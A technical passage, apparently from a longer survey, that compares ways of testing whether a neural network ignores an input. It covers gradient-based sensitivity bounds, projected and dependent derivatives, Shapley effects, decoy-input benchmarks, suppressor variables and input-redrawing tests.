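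Using the covariances makes the bound much tighter. A simpler inequality multiplies the sum of the ν_j by the Poincaré constant of the whole group, which for normal inputs is the largest variance of the data in any direction. For the thermometers, this gives an upper bound of 2 × 221, or about 442, on an output variance of 1.022.

The calculation doesn't require storing A, which for 150,000 pixels would have more than 22 billion entries.

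1. At each row, compute the gradient with respect to the inputs in the group.
2. Pick another row at random and subtract the mean of the data from it.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Square this sum, and average the squares over many rows.

The average estimates E[∇fᵀΣ∇f], because the second row varies in the same way as the data and is independent of the gradient.

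Heredia extends the inequality to non-normal inputs with a Gaussian copula. A copula describes how inputs depend on one another after we replace each value with its percentile. If the copula is Gaussian, converting each input to a normal one with the same percentiles makes the inputs jointly normal. The inequality then holds if we use the covariances of the converted inputs and take slopes with respect to them. Heredia also gives an inequality for the Clayton copula, in which low values tend to occur together more than high values do.

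Heredia tested these bounds on a flood model with eight inputs, six of them in three correlated pairs, using only 80 points per estimate. With Gaussian copulas, the bounds that use the covariances were tighter than the simpler ones for every group. They were also very accurate, except for the effect of the dyke's height on cost. With Clayton copulas, the bounds were also poor for the pair containing the flow rate and the river's roughness coefficient. Some estimates were far too high, because the weights in the formula become very large when an input is close to its minimum.

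**Groups that depend on other inputs.** In many datasets, no group of inputs is independent of the rest. If the inputs are jointly normal, we can still bound a group's conditional effect. We fix the inputs outside the group, as in the argument for a single input, and replace Σ with the group's covariance matrix given those inputs.

In Hart and Gremaud's five-input example, dropping x_1 and x_2 together loses 42% of the output variance, although their separate conditional bounds add up to less than 3%. Given the other three inputs, x_1 has a variance of 0.286, x_2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Their weights are 20 and 16, so the group bound is

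400 × 0.286 + 256 × 1 + 2 × 20 × 16 × 0.5 = 690,

which is 42% of the output variance of 1,633.

The group still has to include every input that can substitute for the feature we are asking about. If we leave out one exact copy, it can replace the copies in the group, so their joint conditional effect is zero. A large bound also doesn't show which members of the group the network uses.

### Projecting gradients onto the data

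Another repair changes the gradients before we square them. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) keep only the part of each gradient that lies in directions in which the data vary. They do this because a network's gradients in the other directions can change while its outputs on the data stay the same.

Anders and colleagues assume that the data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are inputs. At each data point, they fit a flat surface through the nearest neighbours in the training set and project the gradient onto it. If the neighbours are too far apart for this, Anders and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They take the surface's local directions to be those in which the reconstruction moves most when these numbers change.

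Nearest neighbours were enough for MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images. Small colour photographs required the autoencoder method, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected gradients gave less noisy maps of the important pixels, as we would expect if some of the noise came from directions that training does not affect.

Anders and colleagues use the projection to explain individual predictions, but we can also square the projected gradients and average them, as we do for ν_j. This removes one source of the noise floor. A pixel that is always black has a zero entry in every direction in which the data vary, so its projected score is exactly zero, whatever its starting weights.

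Projection also makes the scores of exact copies reproducible. With two copies, the data vary only along the direction in which both rise, and projecting a gradient (a, b) onto it gives (a + b)/2 for both inputs. The three models with different starting weights in the last section each had weights that added up to 1, so every projected score is 0.25. But f = x_1 also gets 0.25 for both inputs, even though it doesn't depend on x_2, because the projection discards the information about which copy the network uses.

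Projection doesn't solve dilution either. With ten copies, every network that computes x from them gets a projected score of 0.01 per copy, so we still need to screen the copies as a group.

Two choices affect the result.

- **The units.** Suppose x_2 is always twice x_1. For f = x_1, the projected gradient is (0.2, 0.4), so the scores are 0.04 for the input the network reads and 0.16 for the one it doesn't. Scaling the inputs to equal variance first makes the two scores equal.
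- **The number of directions.** If the thermometers have a correlation of 0.9999, keeping one direction gives 0.25 for each, and keeping both gives the original 121 and 100. Real data often have no clear point at which to stop.

### Letting the other inputs move with x_j

An ordinary partial derivative holds the other inputs fixed, which correlated inputs rarely are in the data. Dependent derivatives let them move. They rely on what Lamboni (2021) calls a dependency model, which writes all the other inputs as a function of x_j and some independent noise Z:

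X_−j = r_j(x_j, Z).

Substituting this into f gives a function of x_j and Z, which are independent of each other. Its derivative with respect to x_j is

∂f/∂x_j + Σ (∂f/∂x_k)·(∂r_k/∂x_j), summed over all k other than j,

where r_k is the part of r_j that gives x_k. The sum is the effect of the other inputs moving along with x_j. For jointly normal inputs, ∂r_k/∂x_j is the slope of an ordinary regression of x_k on x_j, which equals their correlation when both variances are 1.

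After the substitution, x_j and Z are independent, so the original bound with C_j applies again. But it now bounds the total index of x_j in the rewritten function, which includes the effects of other inputs that vary with x_j.

For f = x_1 and a correlation of ρ, the dependent derivative is 1 for x_1 and ρ for x_2. At ρ = 0.9, x_2 scores 0.81 although the network does not use it. Lamboni and Kucherenko use this function to motivate their method, and argue that x_2 should not be expected to score zero when the inputs are correlated. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how much information x_2 provides about the output, but if it is meant to measure functional dependence, x_2 should score zero.

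If f is linear and the inputs are jointly normal with variance 1, the dependent derivative is the covariance between x_j and the output. Its square divided by D is the share of the output that x_j explains by itself, so in this case dependent derivatives measure association. The thermometers' dependent derivatives are 1.001 and 0.9989, and each reading by itself explains about 98% of the output. These figures describe ordinary days better than the raw scores of 121 and 100 do, but they don't show what happens if one thermometer breaks.

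A dependent derivative can also be zero for an input that the network relies on. Take

f = x_1 − 0.9·x_2,

again with a correlation of 0.9. When x_2 rises by one unit, x_1 rises by 0.9 on average, and the two effects cancel, so the dependent derivative for x_2 is 0 everywhere. Yet the conditional effect of x_2 is 0.154 and the output variance is 0.19, so 81% of the variance remains when x_1 is fixed. A screen based on dependent derivatives would drop x_2.

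The dependency model is another source of uncertainty. We have to estimate how all the other inputs vary with x_j, and Lamboni and Kucherenko note that a different choice of dependency structure gives a different gradient. They mostly use another kind of gradient, which corrects ∇f for the geometry of the dependence. For jointly normal inputs with variance 1, it is Σ⁻¹Σ⁻¹∇f. With f = x_1 and ρ = 0.9, this gives about 50.1 for x_1 and −49.9 for x_2, so the squared scores are about 2,514 and 2,486. These scores grow without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so they are unsuitable for screening with a fixed cutoff.

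In 2026, Lamboni studied indices that do not require choosing a single order in which inputs depend on one another. Each index averages the effect of x_j given each possible subset of the other inputs. Lamboni proves that the Shapley effect, which divides the output variance among the inputs in a similar way, lies between the main and total versions of these indices. For linear functions of jointly normal inputs with no exact redundancy, all three are equal. For f = x_1 and ρ = 0.9, all three assign 59.5% of the variance to x_1 and 40.5% to x_2.

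Computing the indices directly can take up to 5,040 model runs per sample point when ten inputs all depend on one another, and about 7.4 million when twenty do. Lamboni therefore provides upper bounds for the total indices, some of them based on ordinary gradients. But the conditional effect is only one of the d equally weighted parts averaged in a total index, so it can be sizeable even when the index is small. If twenty inputs all depend on one another, an index of 1% allows a conditional effect of up to 20% of the output variance.

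### How the repairs treat an input that the network never reads

The table shows the scores for f = x_1 when x_1 and x_2 have a correlation of 0.9. The projection keeps only the direction in which both inputs rise together.

| Measure | x_1 | x_2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν_j | 1 | 0 | Slope with the other inputs fixed |
| (1 − R²)·ν_j | 0.19 | 0 | Upper bound on the conditional effect |
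| Squared projected gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | Response to the inputs' shared movement |
| Squared dependent derivative | 1 | 0.81 | Association, in this linear example |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 | A mixture of association and conditional effect |

Suppose the law forbids a lender to use x_2. The zeros correctly show that the network doesn't read x_2, while the 0.81 correctly shows that its decisions still closely follow x_2 through x_1. A lender may be accountable for both facts, but no single score in the table captures both. Group screening doesn't distinguish them either, since the bound for x_1 and x_2 together is 1, the whole output variance, whichever of the two columns the network reads.

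## How has the screen done on networks trained with known irrelevant inputs?

Researchers usually test a screen on trained networks using data they control. They compute a label from a few inputs, add columns of random numbers, called decoys, and check whether the decoys rank last by score.

Decoys are irrelevant to the label by design, but an overfitted network can still use them, so knowing which inputs are decoys doesn't establish which inputs the network ignores. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024), Passemiers, Folco and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 examples in which every input was a decoy. With 64 decoys, a network could fit the labels of all 1,000 examples. Its output depended only on decoys, so a method that scored every decoy zero would have been wrong about the network.

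An earlier version of the same work, *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (2023), already makes the point that if a network relies on irrelevant inputs, any method applied to that network will necessarily score them highly. A benchmark with decoys therefore tests the training and the screen together, and a bad result could come from either.

### Rings and quadrants

The benchmark has 1,000 examples and between 2 and 2,048 inputs, all uniform and independent. In two of its tasks, only two inputs determine the label. In the ring task, the label is positive if the point (x_1, x_2) lies in a ring around the centre of the square. In the XOR task, it is positive if one of the two inputs is above its midpoint and the other is below. Either input alone gives some information about the label in the ring task but none in the XOR task.

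Passemiers and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. For each input, they averaged the absolute values of the gradients over held-out examples, which is the α = 1 member of the family that contains √ν_j. They counted how many of the two relevant inputs ranked in the top two. The table shows the 2023 results, averaged over the eleven numbers of inputs. The row for guessing gives the expected score of a random ranking, which is as high as 18% because the average includes the case with only two inputs, where every ranking is perfect.

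| Method | Ring | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Averaged absolute gradients | 25.8% | 53.8% |
| Setting one input at a time to its midpoint | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data on one input at a time. It does well on the ring because a single split on either ring input helps separate the classes. In the XOR task, a first split on a relevant input doesn't help, and the forest does no better than the gradients.

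Much of the gradients' failure on the ring comes from the training. With more than 32 inputs, the networks predicted held-out labels hardly better than chance, so they had learned little about the ring for any score to detect. The third row of the table supports this explanation. Its score doesn't use derivatives, yet the results are almost identical, which suggests that the networks did respond to the decoys.

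But training can't explain all of the errors. If the gradients had ranked inputs perfectly in networks with up to 32 inputs and at random in larger ones, the average would have been 46%, well above 25.8%. The gradients must also have ranked decoys too high in some of the smaller networks, which still predicted better than chance.

The 2024 version used a weaker weight penalty, and the gradients scored 31.8% on the ring and 57.6% on XOR. Passemiers and colleagues also had a program search for better network settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, for up to 12 hours per dataset. With many decoys, the networks still ranked a positive example above a negative one only about 57% of the time on both tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

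LassoNet, a network that can drop inputs during training and uses held-out data to decide how many, did better on XOR. It ranked both relevant inputs first at every size up to 512 but found neither at 1,024 or 2,048. It was also the only model that did not fit the labels when all its inputs were decoys. A better training method can therefore improve a screen more than a better score can, at least when examples are scarce.

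The same weakness appeared on MADELON, a dataset that has 20 relevant inputs and comes from a 2003 feature-selection contest. For each method, Passemiers and colleagues trained a random forest on the 20 inputs it ranked highest. On a combined accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the score was 0.613 with the inputs ranked highest by gradients and 0.965 with those ranked highest by a random forest. The methods were nearly tied on most of the other ten datasets in that comparison.

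### Inputs that share a cause with the label

Another task in the benchmark uses a graphical model, a set of variables in which some cause others. Seven inputs cause the label, directly or through other variables. The number of predictive inputs rises to 81 if we include those that correlate with the label only because they share a cause with it.

For example, losing a job can lead people to miss phone bills and default on loans. Missed phone bills then help predict default without causing it. A lender's network may well use them, and a large derivative would correctly reflect that use. But this benchmark would count the large derivative as an error if it treated only causes as relevant.

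By that standard, the averaged gradients placed one of the seven causes (14.3%) in the top seven, while random forests placed 21.4%. When all 81 predictive inputs counted, the gradients placed 9.9% of them in the top 81, and random forests placed 12.8%. None of the methods was clearly better than the others at separating causes from mere correlates.

It would be surprising if any of them were, since what causes the label is a fact about the world outside the network. The low score for all 81 inputs is a bigger problem for a screen, because these inputs help predict the label.

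### How much credit goes to noise

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used more data and fewer irrelevant inputs. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, 20 inputs and three classes. The class depended on five inputs in the linear and "sparse" nonlinear tasks, and on six in a task built from products of inputs. The other 14 or 15 inputs were noise.

Katakam scored predictions one at a time. Each method divided 100% of the credit for a prediction among the inputs, and the table shows the average share that went to noise. Multiplying each gradient by its input is the method closest to a plain derivative. SHAP approximates Shapley values for a single prediction. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, removes the directions with small eigenvalues from the average gradient outer product, multiplies the gradient by the resulting matrix, and then multiplies by the input's distance from its mean.

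| Method | Linear | Sparse | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every input | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Gradient times input | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |

These tests compare each method's results with the formula that generated the labels. Katakam leaves out examples that the network classified wrongly, because the network may have used other inputs to reach those answers, but it could have done the same for correct answers. The networks in the two nonlinear tasks fitted all their training labels, including the random errors, and may have used the noise inputs to do so. AGOP-IxG gives the least credit to noise partly because it removes weak directions from the gradient. This brings its results closer to the formula but may also hide some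 of what the network does.

Katakam never ranks the inputs by ν_j, the diagonal entries of the matrix, but does report how many eigenvalues exceeded 1% of the largest in one run. We can infer something about the squared averages from this count.

1. A function of six inputs has at most six non-zero eigenvalues. In the task with products, 19 of the 20 were above the threshold.
2. Deleting the rows and columns of the six informative inputs can remove at most six of these large eigenvalues. The part of the matrix for the 14 noise inputs therefore has at least 13.
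3. The eigenvalues of that part add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the ν_j of the noise inputs. This sum is more than 13% of the largest eigenvalue.
4. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any single ν_j.

The noise inputs' scores added up to more than 13% of the highest input score, an average of almost 1% each. In the sparse task, with 12 large eigenvalues, the 15 noise inputs' scores added up to more than 7%. These networks did not ignore their noise inputs, even with 4,000 training examples and only 20 inputs. The derivatives are of the winning class's logit, so part of this effect might cancel in the probabilities.

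### When the network predicts well

Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) judged gradients more favorably in *ChaosMining*. They computed labels from 15 formulas with one to ten inputs and added 100 noise inputs by default. They used 10,000 examples, ten times as many as Passemiers and colleagues.

The study compared the unsquared gradient with three other methods: integrated gradients, the related method DeepLift, and replacing inputs with zero. The gradient was the best at picking out the predictive inputs. It was also the most consistent, in that its top inputs for single examples agreed best with its average over the whole dataset. But it matched the formulas' true derivatives less well than two of the other methods matched their own true values. The gradient could therefore be a good guide to which inputs matter even when its size was wrong.

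Every method worked better on networks that predicted more accurately. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they pasted small photographs into large images of random noise and trained networks to recognise them. They drew a rectangle around the pixels with the largest gradients and measured its overlap with the true location, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the photograph was always in the centre, a network with 83% accuracy had an overlap of 0.74, and one with 48% accuracy had 0.085. Two networks that never learned the task had 0.021, about what a rectangle around the whole image would get.

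Accuracy wasn't the only factor, though. When pictures of flowers replaced the noise, a network with just 54% accuracy had an overlap of 0.72.

Shi and colleagues also removed inputs in stages. They trained a network, dropped the half of the inputs with the lowest scores, trained a new network on the rest, and repeated the process. On five of the formulas, this method chose better inputs than the same procedure with linear models, decision trees or support vector machines. Each round leaves fewer decoys for the next network to fit, which can help in finding relevant inputs but doesn't show what the first network ignored.

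In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa, Silva and Grisci (2026) multiply each input by an adjustable weight before it enters an already trained network. They train only these weights, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero, and leave the network unchanged. The final weights serve as the scores, so this method doesn't average input gradients.

On an XOR task with two relevant inputs out of 50, it found both every time, as did every other method tested. On a harder task with 30 relevant inputs out of 100, 90.6% of the inputs it ranked in the top 30 were relevant. The other methods, which included integrated gradients but not plain averaged derivatives, scored between 96% and 99%.

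The learned weights also improved the network's predictions on the harder task, which makes them hard to interpret as a description of the original network. A weight can shrink, possibly to zero, either because the network ignores the input or because it uses the input badly.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

An input can be unrelated to the label and still improve predictions. Suppose the label z is 1 or −1, one sensor reads x_1 = z + η, where η is noise, and a second sensor reads only the noise, x_2 = η. x_2 alone gives no information about z, but x_1 − x_2 equals z. Statisticians call an input like x_2 a suppressor variable.

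Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case, in which the noise in the two sensors is normal with standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c. The best classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

w_2 / w_1 = −c·s_1 / s_2.

The derivatives are the weights, so the ratio of ν_2 to ν_1 is c²·s_1²/s_2². Take s_1² = 0.8 and s_2² = 0.5, as in the paper's illustrations, with a correlation of 0.8, and scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. Then ν_1 is 0.494 and ν_2 is 0.506, so the suppressor, which is unrelated to the label, has the higher score. Multiplying each score by the variance of its input reverses the order, to 0.89 and 0.25, but the suppressor's score is still far from zero.

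Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure because they require an important input to have a statistical association with the label. For our question it is the right answer, because the classifier clearly depends on x_2. Although x_2 has no relevance alone, adding it to x_1 raises the best possible accuracy from 87% to 97%.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that several methods besides gradients, including SHAP and shuffling an input's values, also failed to reject suppressors in a linear benchmark. It recommends simulations with realistic data from one's own field to find out how much suppressors matter there.

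*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use an attribute only as a suppressor, to remove variation related to it from other inputs. Suppose a lender's network takes two inputs: x_1, a measure of creditworthiness that a person's group membership distorts, and x_2, which records the group. A network that computes x_1 − x_2 has ν_2 = 1, so it does use the group, but its output is unrelated to the group. If the lender deletes x_2 to comply with the law and retrains, the new network has only the distorted measure, and its decisions will correlate with group membership.

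Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the idea to nonlinear networks. They hid a T or L shape in 64-by-64-pixel images and trained networks to classify the images. The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use the pixels around a shape to estimate the noise inside it, then subtract that noise.

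Their accuracy figures suggest that the networks did so. In the simplest task, a linear classifier was right 90% of the time with independent noise and 100% of the time with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed noise.

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen methods, including the absolute gradient, by how much of each image's score fell on the shapes. Smoothed backgrounds lowered the results in most cases. In some tasks, a filter that marks edges in the image without using the network did better than nearly all the methods.

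The study's measures are lenient towards maps that miss some of the shape's pixels, because a network may not use them all. They make no such allowance for maps that highlight background pixels, although a network that cancels noise does use those pixels. The study therefore shows that these maps are a poor guide to where the shapes are, but not that they misrepresent which pixels the networks use. It scores each image separately and shows averages over many images only as pictures, so it gives no measured error rate for a screen.

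### Comparing networks that need an input with networks that don't

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, came closer to knowing what the networks use. They pasted ten kinds of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

They checked the difference by removing the objects. The object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The scene network therefore relies less on the objects than on the scenery they cover, though this doesn't prove that it ignores them.

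For the scene network, a good method should give an area a lower score when an object covers it. Of the methods tested, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, did this most often. Yang and Kim explain that if an object appears in every class, training makes the gradient with respect to it small. This is encouraging for a screen because it suggests that networks can learn to largely ignore unhelpful inputs.

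The plain gradient did worse in the comparison between networks. Its scores, averaged over each object's pixels and then over many images, differed little between the object network and the scene network.

In a finer test, Yang and Kim varied the number of scene types that contained a dog during training. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog from a bamboo forest cut accuracy from 97% to 78%. When every scene type had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The gradient scores differed much less between the networks than these drops in accuracy did. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores and rescaled each image's scores to run from 0 to 1, which may have hidden differences that would be visible in ν_j.

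### Would squares have done better?

None of these benchmarks ranks inputs by the average squared derivative. The closest, by Passemiers and colleagues, uses absolute values averaged over many examples. Its results only partly apply to ν_j, because the two averages can rank inputs differently.

Suppose a network's slope for a relevant input is 1 in 4% of cases and 0 in the rest, while its slope for a decoy is 0.1 everywhere. The decoy ranks first by mean absolute slope (0.1 versus 0.04), but the relevant input ranks first by mean squared slope (0.04 versus 0.01). Averaging squared slopes might therefore help on the ring task, because a network that has learned the ring should be steepest near the ring's edges.

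Averaging squared slopes could also make the screen worse. If a network uses a decoy to memorise a few examples, its slope for the decoy might be 5 in 0.5% of cases and zero in the rest. The decoy's mean square would then be 0.125, higher than the 0.09 of a relevant input with a slope of 0.3 everywhere, even though the decoy's mean absolute slope is twelve times smaller. Neither average could have recovered the relevant inputs for the ring networks that learned almost nothing.

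The most direct evidence on averaging squared gradients is still Horel and Giesecke's simulation, in which the one irrelevant input scored far below the others. But that task was much easier than any with hundreds of irrelevant inputs.

### The missing experiment

A screen for ignored inputs needs a test on networks that, by design, ignore inputs strongly correlated with the ones they use. None of the benchmarks above include such a test. Most of their decoys are independent of the relevant inputs. The smoothed backgrounds in *XAI-TRIS* are correlated with the shapes, but nothing prevented the networks from using them.

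The simplest way to build a network with known irrelevant inputs is to hold those inputs' first-layer weights at zero. This would be a good test for measures that give credit to correlated inputs, but not for ν_j, which would be exactly zero for those inputs. A harder and more realistic test is to let the network read the inputs, so that it has to learn to ignore them.

1. Take a real dataset with strongly correlated columns and choose some columns for the network to ignore.
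2. Train a "teacher" network without those columns.
3. Shuffle the chosen columns and train a "student" network on all the columns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, with some random noise added. The shuffled columns can't stand in for the others, so the student has no reason to use them.
4. Train a second student in the same way, but without shuffling. It can use the chosen columns as substitutes.
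5. In both students, change each chosen input on its own over its whole range and record how far the output moves. Compare this with the verdict of the screen.

The fifth step establishes which inputs each network actually uses, whatever the data suggest. The experiment would show how often the screen flags inputs that a network has learned to ignore, and how often it drops inputs that the network uses but whose scores are low because they are split across several columns.

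It would also test the earlier least-squares formula for the noise floor. Under that formula, the second student's score for a column with an R² of 0.99 should be about 100 times the first student's. Early stopping or a weight penalty should narrow this gap, but the formula alone doesn't show by how much.

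## Which other tests can settle whether an input is ignored?

Averaging derivatives is a quick substitute for changing an input and checking whether the output changes. That experiment is fast enough to run directly on small networks, and several other tests are also available. The tests often disagree because they measure different kinds of "use".

### Reading the weights

The output can't depend on x_j if all its first-layer weights are zero and it enters the network nowhere else. No test on a finite sample is as conclusive as checking this.

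Non-zero weights don't prove that a network uses an input, though, because later layers can cancel their effect. Suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, x_1 + x_2), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The first-layer weights are all 1, but the output is always 0. A threshold can also make an input irrelevant. Suppose a single unit takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and outputs yes when 3·x_1 + x_2 is above 1.5. The sum is 0 or 1 when x_1 = 0 and 3 or 4 when x_1 = 1, so x_2 never changes the output.

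Finding out whether a non-zero weight matters can be very hard. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that deciding whether an input can ever change the answer is coNP-complete even for perceptrons, which are single units like the one above. Two cases that differ only in x_j and get different answers prove the dependence, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always confirm that no such pair exists. This is a worst-case result, and with 20 binary inputs a computer can try all million or so combinations.

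A user who needs proof that a network ignores x_j can often get it by editing the network. Setting the first-layer weights of x_j to zero is equivalent to fixing x_j at 0 for every example. Also adding v times the old weights to the first-layer biases is equivalent to fixing it at v instead. The edited network provably ignores x_j, and it can replace the original if the outputs on real data hardly change.

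### Redrawing the input

The direct experiment replaces x_j with a new draw x_j′, keeps the other inputs, and computes

T_j = ½·E[(f(x) − f(x with x_j′ in place of x_j))²].

For independent inputs, this equals D·S_j^tot, which the derivative bound can only overestimate. Redrawing also works for binary inputs, hard thresholds and gaps in the data.

By the mean value theorem, the difference in outputs equals x_j − x_j′ times the slope at some point between the two values. Sobol' and Kucherenko use this to derive a lower bound that accompanies their upper bound for limited slopes. The total index is at least σ_j²c²/D if the slope's absolute value never falls below c. They also suggest σ_j²·ν_j/D as a rough estimate of the index for a uniform input when f is nearly linear in x_j, but they have no reliable estimate of its error. For the rapid ripple in the earlier example, the rough estimate is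 about 50, while the true index is 0.0006.

Redrawing takes (d + 1)·N evaluations for d inputs and N rows, by Hart and Gremaud's count. Gradients take only as much computation as four to six evaluations per row. With 23 inputs, redrawing therefore takes about five times as much computation as gradients, which hardly matters for a small network. With 150,000 pixels, it takes at least 25,000 times as much.

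Derivatives give a weaker guarantee than redrawing inputs, but they are worth using when there are thousands of continuous inputs or when each evaluation is slow. Even then, we can combine derivatives with redrawing. A single non-zero slope proves that the network reads an input, so only the inputs with slopes at or near zero need redrawing. If thousands remain, we can redraw them all at once, with one extra forward pass per row, and test them further only if the output changes. Each input's new value should come from a different row. If x_1 and x_2 are copies and f = x_1 − x_2, taking both values from the same row would keep the output at 0.

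Redrawing can still miss an input that matters only in rare cases. In the earlier example f = x_1 + 3·b·x_2, a new x_2 changes the output only in the one row in a thousand where b = 1. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) calculate how many evaluations a blind search for an effect can need. For ten pixels and a network whose output never changes faster than its input, the search needs about 20,000 evaluations to determine, with a success rate above 90%, whether changing the pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

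### Where the new value comes from

For correlated inputs, the result depends on how we draw x_j′. The simplest choice is to take it from a random row, which draws it from the marginal distribution of x_j. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, note that this index is zero only if the model does not depend on x_j. More exactly, the index covers every value that x_j takes in the data, combined with every setting of the other inputs, so it can detect a dependence that never appears on real rows. For f = max(0, x_1 − x_2 − 1) with x_1 and x_2 always equal, both derivative scores are 0 on the data, but redrawing x_1 gives an index of 0.14.

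However, many of the new rows are unrealistic. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Training does little to control the network's output for such rows, so a large T_j may describe behaviour that never occurs in practice. For the two thermometers, with f = 11·x_1 − 10·x_2, redrawing the second reading gives T_2 = 100, about 98 times the output variance. Unrealistic rows don't make a zero less trustworthy, and an output change on such a row still proves that the network reads the input.

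Permutation importance, a popular relative of this test, shuffles column j and records how much the prediction error rises. Borgonovo and colleagues show that the rise is 2·T_j if the error is squared and the model predicts perfectly. If the predictions are imperfect, permutation importance can miss an input that the network uses. In the earlier example, the network computes x_1 + 0.3·x_2 and the label is x_1 plus noise. Shuffling x_2 replaces one random error with another of the same size, so the importance is 0 although T_2 is 0.09. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that this can't happen to a least-squares regression scored on its own training data, because its residuals are uncorrelated with its inputs. Comparing outputs is a safer way to find out which inputs a network uses than comparing losses.

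We can avoid unrealistic rows by drawing x_j′ from its distribution given the other inputs. T_j then becomes the conditional effect, E[Var(f | X_−j)]. One way to make such draws is to predict x_j from the other inputs, shuffle the prediction errors between rows, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues tried this on two uniform inputs with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new points fell outside the possible range. They fix this by converting each input to a normal scale first and converting the result back afterwards. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the data if the copula is Gaussian. The method needs a regression for every input as well as the forward passes.

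Conditional redrawing fails for duplicates, since exact copies have no conditional effect. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) gives an example without copies, in which x_1 is the square of x_2, and x_2 is symmetric around zero. If the function uses only x_1, both inputs still score zero, because x_2 determines x_1 and the function doesn't use x_2. A table of correlations wouldn't reveal the problem, since the two inputs are uncorrelated.

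Borgonovo and colleagues also propose a compromise that moves x_j only a short way. They divide its range into K intervals, move each row's x_j to the two ends of its own interval, and take half the mean squared difference between the outputs. The new rows stay close to real ones, but the score depends heavily on K. For f = x_1 with x_1 uniform between 0 and 1, the score is 0.005 with ten intervals, while the variance is 0.083. A second version divides each difference by the interval's width before squaring, which makes it a finite-step version of ν_j.

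### Retraining without the input

Statisticians call the leave-one-out measure, the rise in error after retraining without x_j, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). For squared error and ideal training, Du and colleagues prove that it equals

E[Var(μ | X_−j)],

where μ is the best possible prediction of the label from all the inputs. This is the conditional effect again, but for μ instead of the network's own function f. LOCO therefore measures relevance, specifically what x_j adds to the other inputs.

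Retraining without an input could easily lead a lender to the wrong conclusion. If the original network reads x_1 and the data contain a copy, x_2, a network retrained without x_1 can use the copy and predict just as well. The error then doesn't rise, even though the original network depends entirely on x_1. The test also requires d extra training runs, and the error varies somewhat from run to run even when nothing else changes, so detecting small effects takes several runs per input.

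### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the output variance among the inputs so that the shares are never negative and add up to 1. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, start from the share of variance that a set u of inputs explains,

c(u) = Var(E[f | X_u]) / D.

Now add the inputs one at a time in a random order and record how much c rises when x_j enters. The average rise over all possible orders is the Shapley effect,

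Sh_j = Σ_u [|u|!·(d − |u| − 1)! / d!]·[c(u ∪ {j}) − c(u)],

where u runs over all sets of inputs that exclude x_j.

With two inputs there are two orders. Take f = x_1, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. If x_2 enters first, it explains ρ² of the variance, because it helps to predict x_1. If it enters second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley effect is therefore ρ²/2, although f does not depend on it. The effect of x_1 is 1 − ρ²/2. If the inputs are exact copies, each has an effect of one half. Iooss and Prieur report more generally that two inputs that determine each other have equal Shapley effects.

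So a positive Shapley effect doesn't show that the network reads an input. A zero effect is more informative. None of the rises can be negative, so they must all be zero, including the rise when the input enters last, which is the conditional effect. But the network may still read the input on rows unlike those in the data.

The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 23 inputs, each Shapley effect averages over more than four million sets, so practical methods sample some of the orders at random.

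### Disentangled and decorrelated importance

Du and colleagues designed disentangled feature importance (DFI) to credit inputs that share information. It has three steps.

1. Convert the correlated inputs into new coordinates that are independent of one another.
2. Compute the conditional effect of each new coordinate on the prediction.
3. Pass each effect back to the original inputs in proportion to the squared derivative of each input with respect to that coordinate.

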